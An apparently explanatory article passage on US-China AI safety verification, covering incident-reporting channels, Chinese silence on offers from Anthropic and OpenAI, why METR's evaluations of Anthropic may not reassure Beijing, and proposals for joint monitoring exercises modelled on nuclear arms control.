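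The incident channel may still depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree which ones to pass on. Because a government can't warn another about an accident a company has kept secret, an American reporting law could make an agreement with China more useful even if Chinese officials never inspected an American laboratory.

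### Has anyone in China answered the companies' offers?

No Chinese developer or official is known to have replied to the offers that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. Xi's remarks on human control are compatible with outside inspection but don't mention it. Chinese companies do sometimes sign international pledges. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but governments had organised that summit and invited companies from several countries.

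Amodei's proposal gives China much less reason to reply. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from it, and says that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese developer that admitted inspectors would take on the burden of inspection and still face the export controls, though Amodei may be right that this approach improves America's bargaining position. China would be more likely to answer an offer that stated what it would receive in return.

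### Why METR's reports may tell Beijing little

An American reader can reasonably take some comfort from METR's work at Anthropic, because METR takes no payment from the company, has criticised it in public and could lose its reputation if it hid a serious problem. Chinese officials would notice instead that METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose, and that it works under American law. They might suspect that the US government could order METR to keep quiet, or could do sensitive work where METR doesn't inspect.

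METR examines whether Anthropic's models and safety practices are as the company describes them, while Beijing would care about military uses of American AI and secret government projects. METR's access excludes customer data, so it may see little of what a military customer does with Claude. Even a favorable report on Anthropic would not cover the developers that have not admitted evaluators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American voter and a Chinese official both start with a 50% belief that an American company is keeping a promise to limit its research. Both expect a company that keeps its promise to get a clean report 95% of the time. The voter thinks a company that breaks its promise would get a clean report 30% of the time, while the official, who distrusts the evaluator, thinks it would get one 90% of the time. After a clean report, the voter's belief rises to 76% but the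 official's only to 51%. Americans can test the reasoning by asking themselves how much a Chinese nonprofit's report on DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would reassure them.

The 1967 safeguards offer avoided this problem by using an international agency's inspectors, and Argentina and Brazil did so by creating a joint agency. An arrangement that reassured Beijing would probably need Chinese inspectors or an international body with Chinese members. The American companies' current programmes provide for neither.

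The companies' programmes could still contribute methods. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, and suggests that laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists begin with unofficial exercises that measure what a monitoring system detects and what it leaks. An American developer could take part with an old model and invented records, letting Chinese scientists try to extract its secrets before either government risked real ones.
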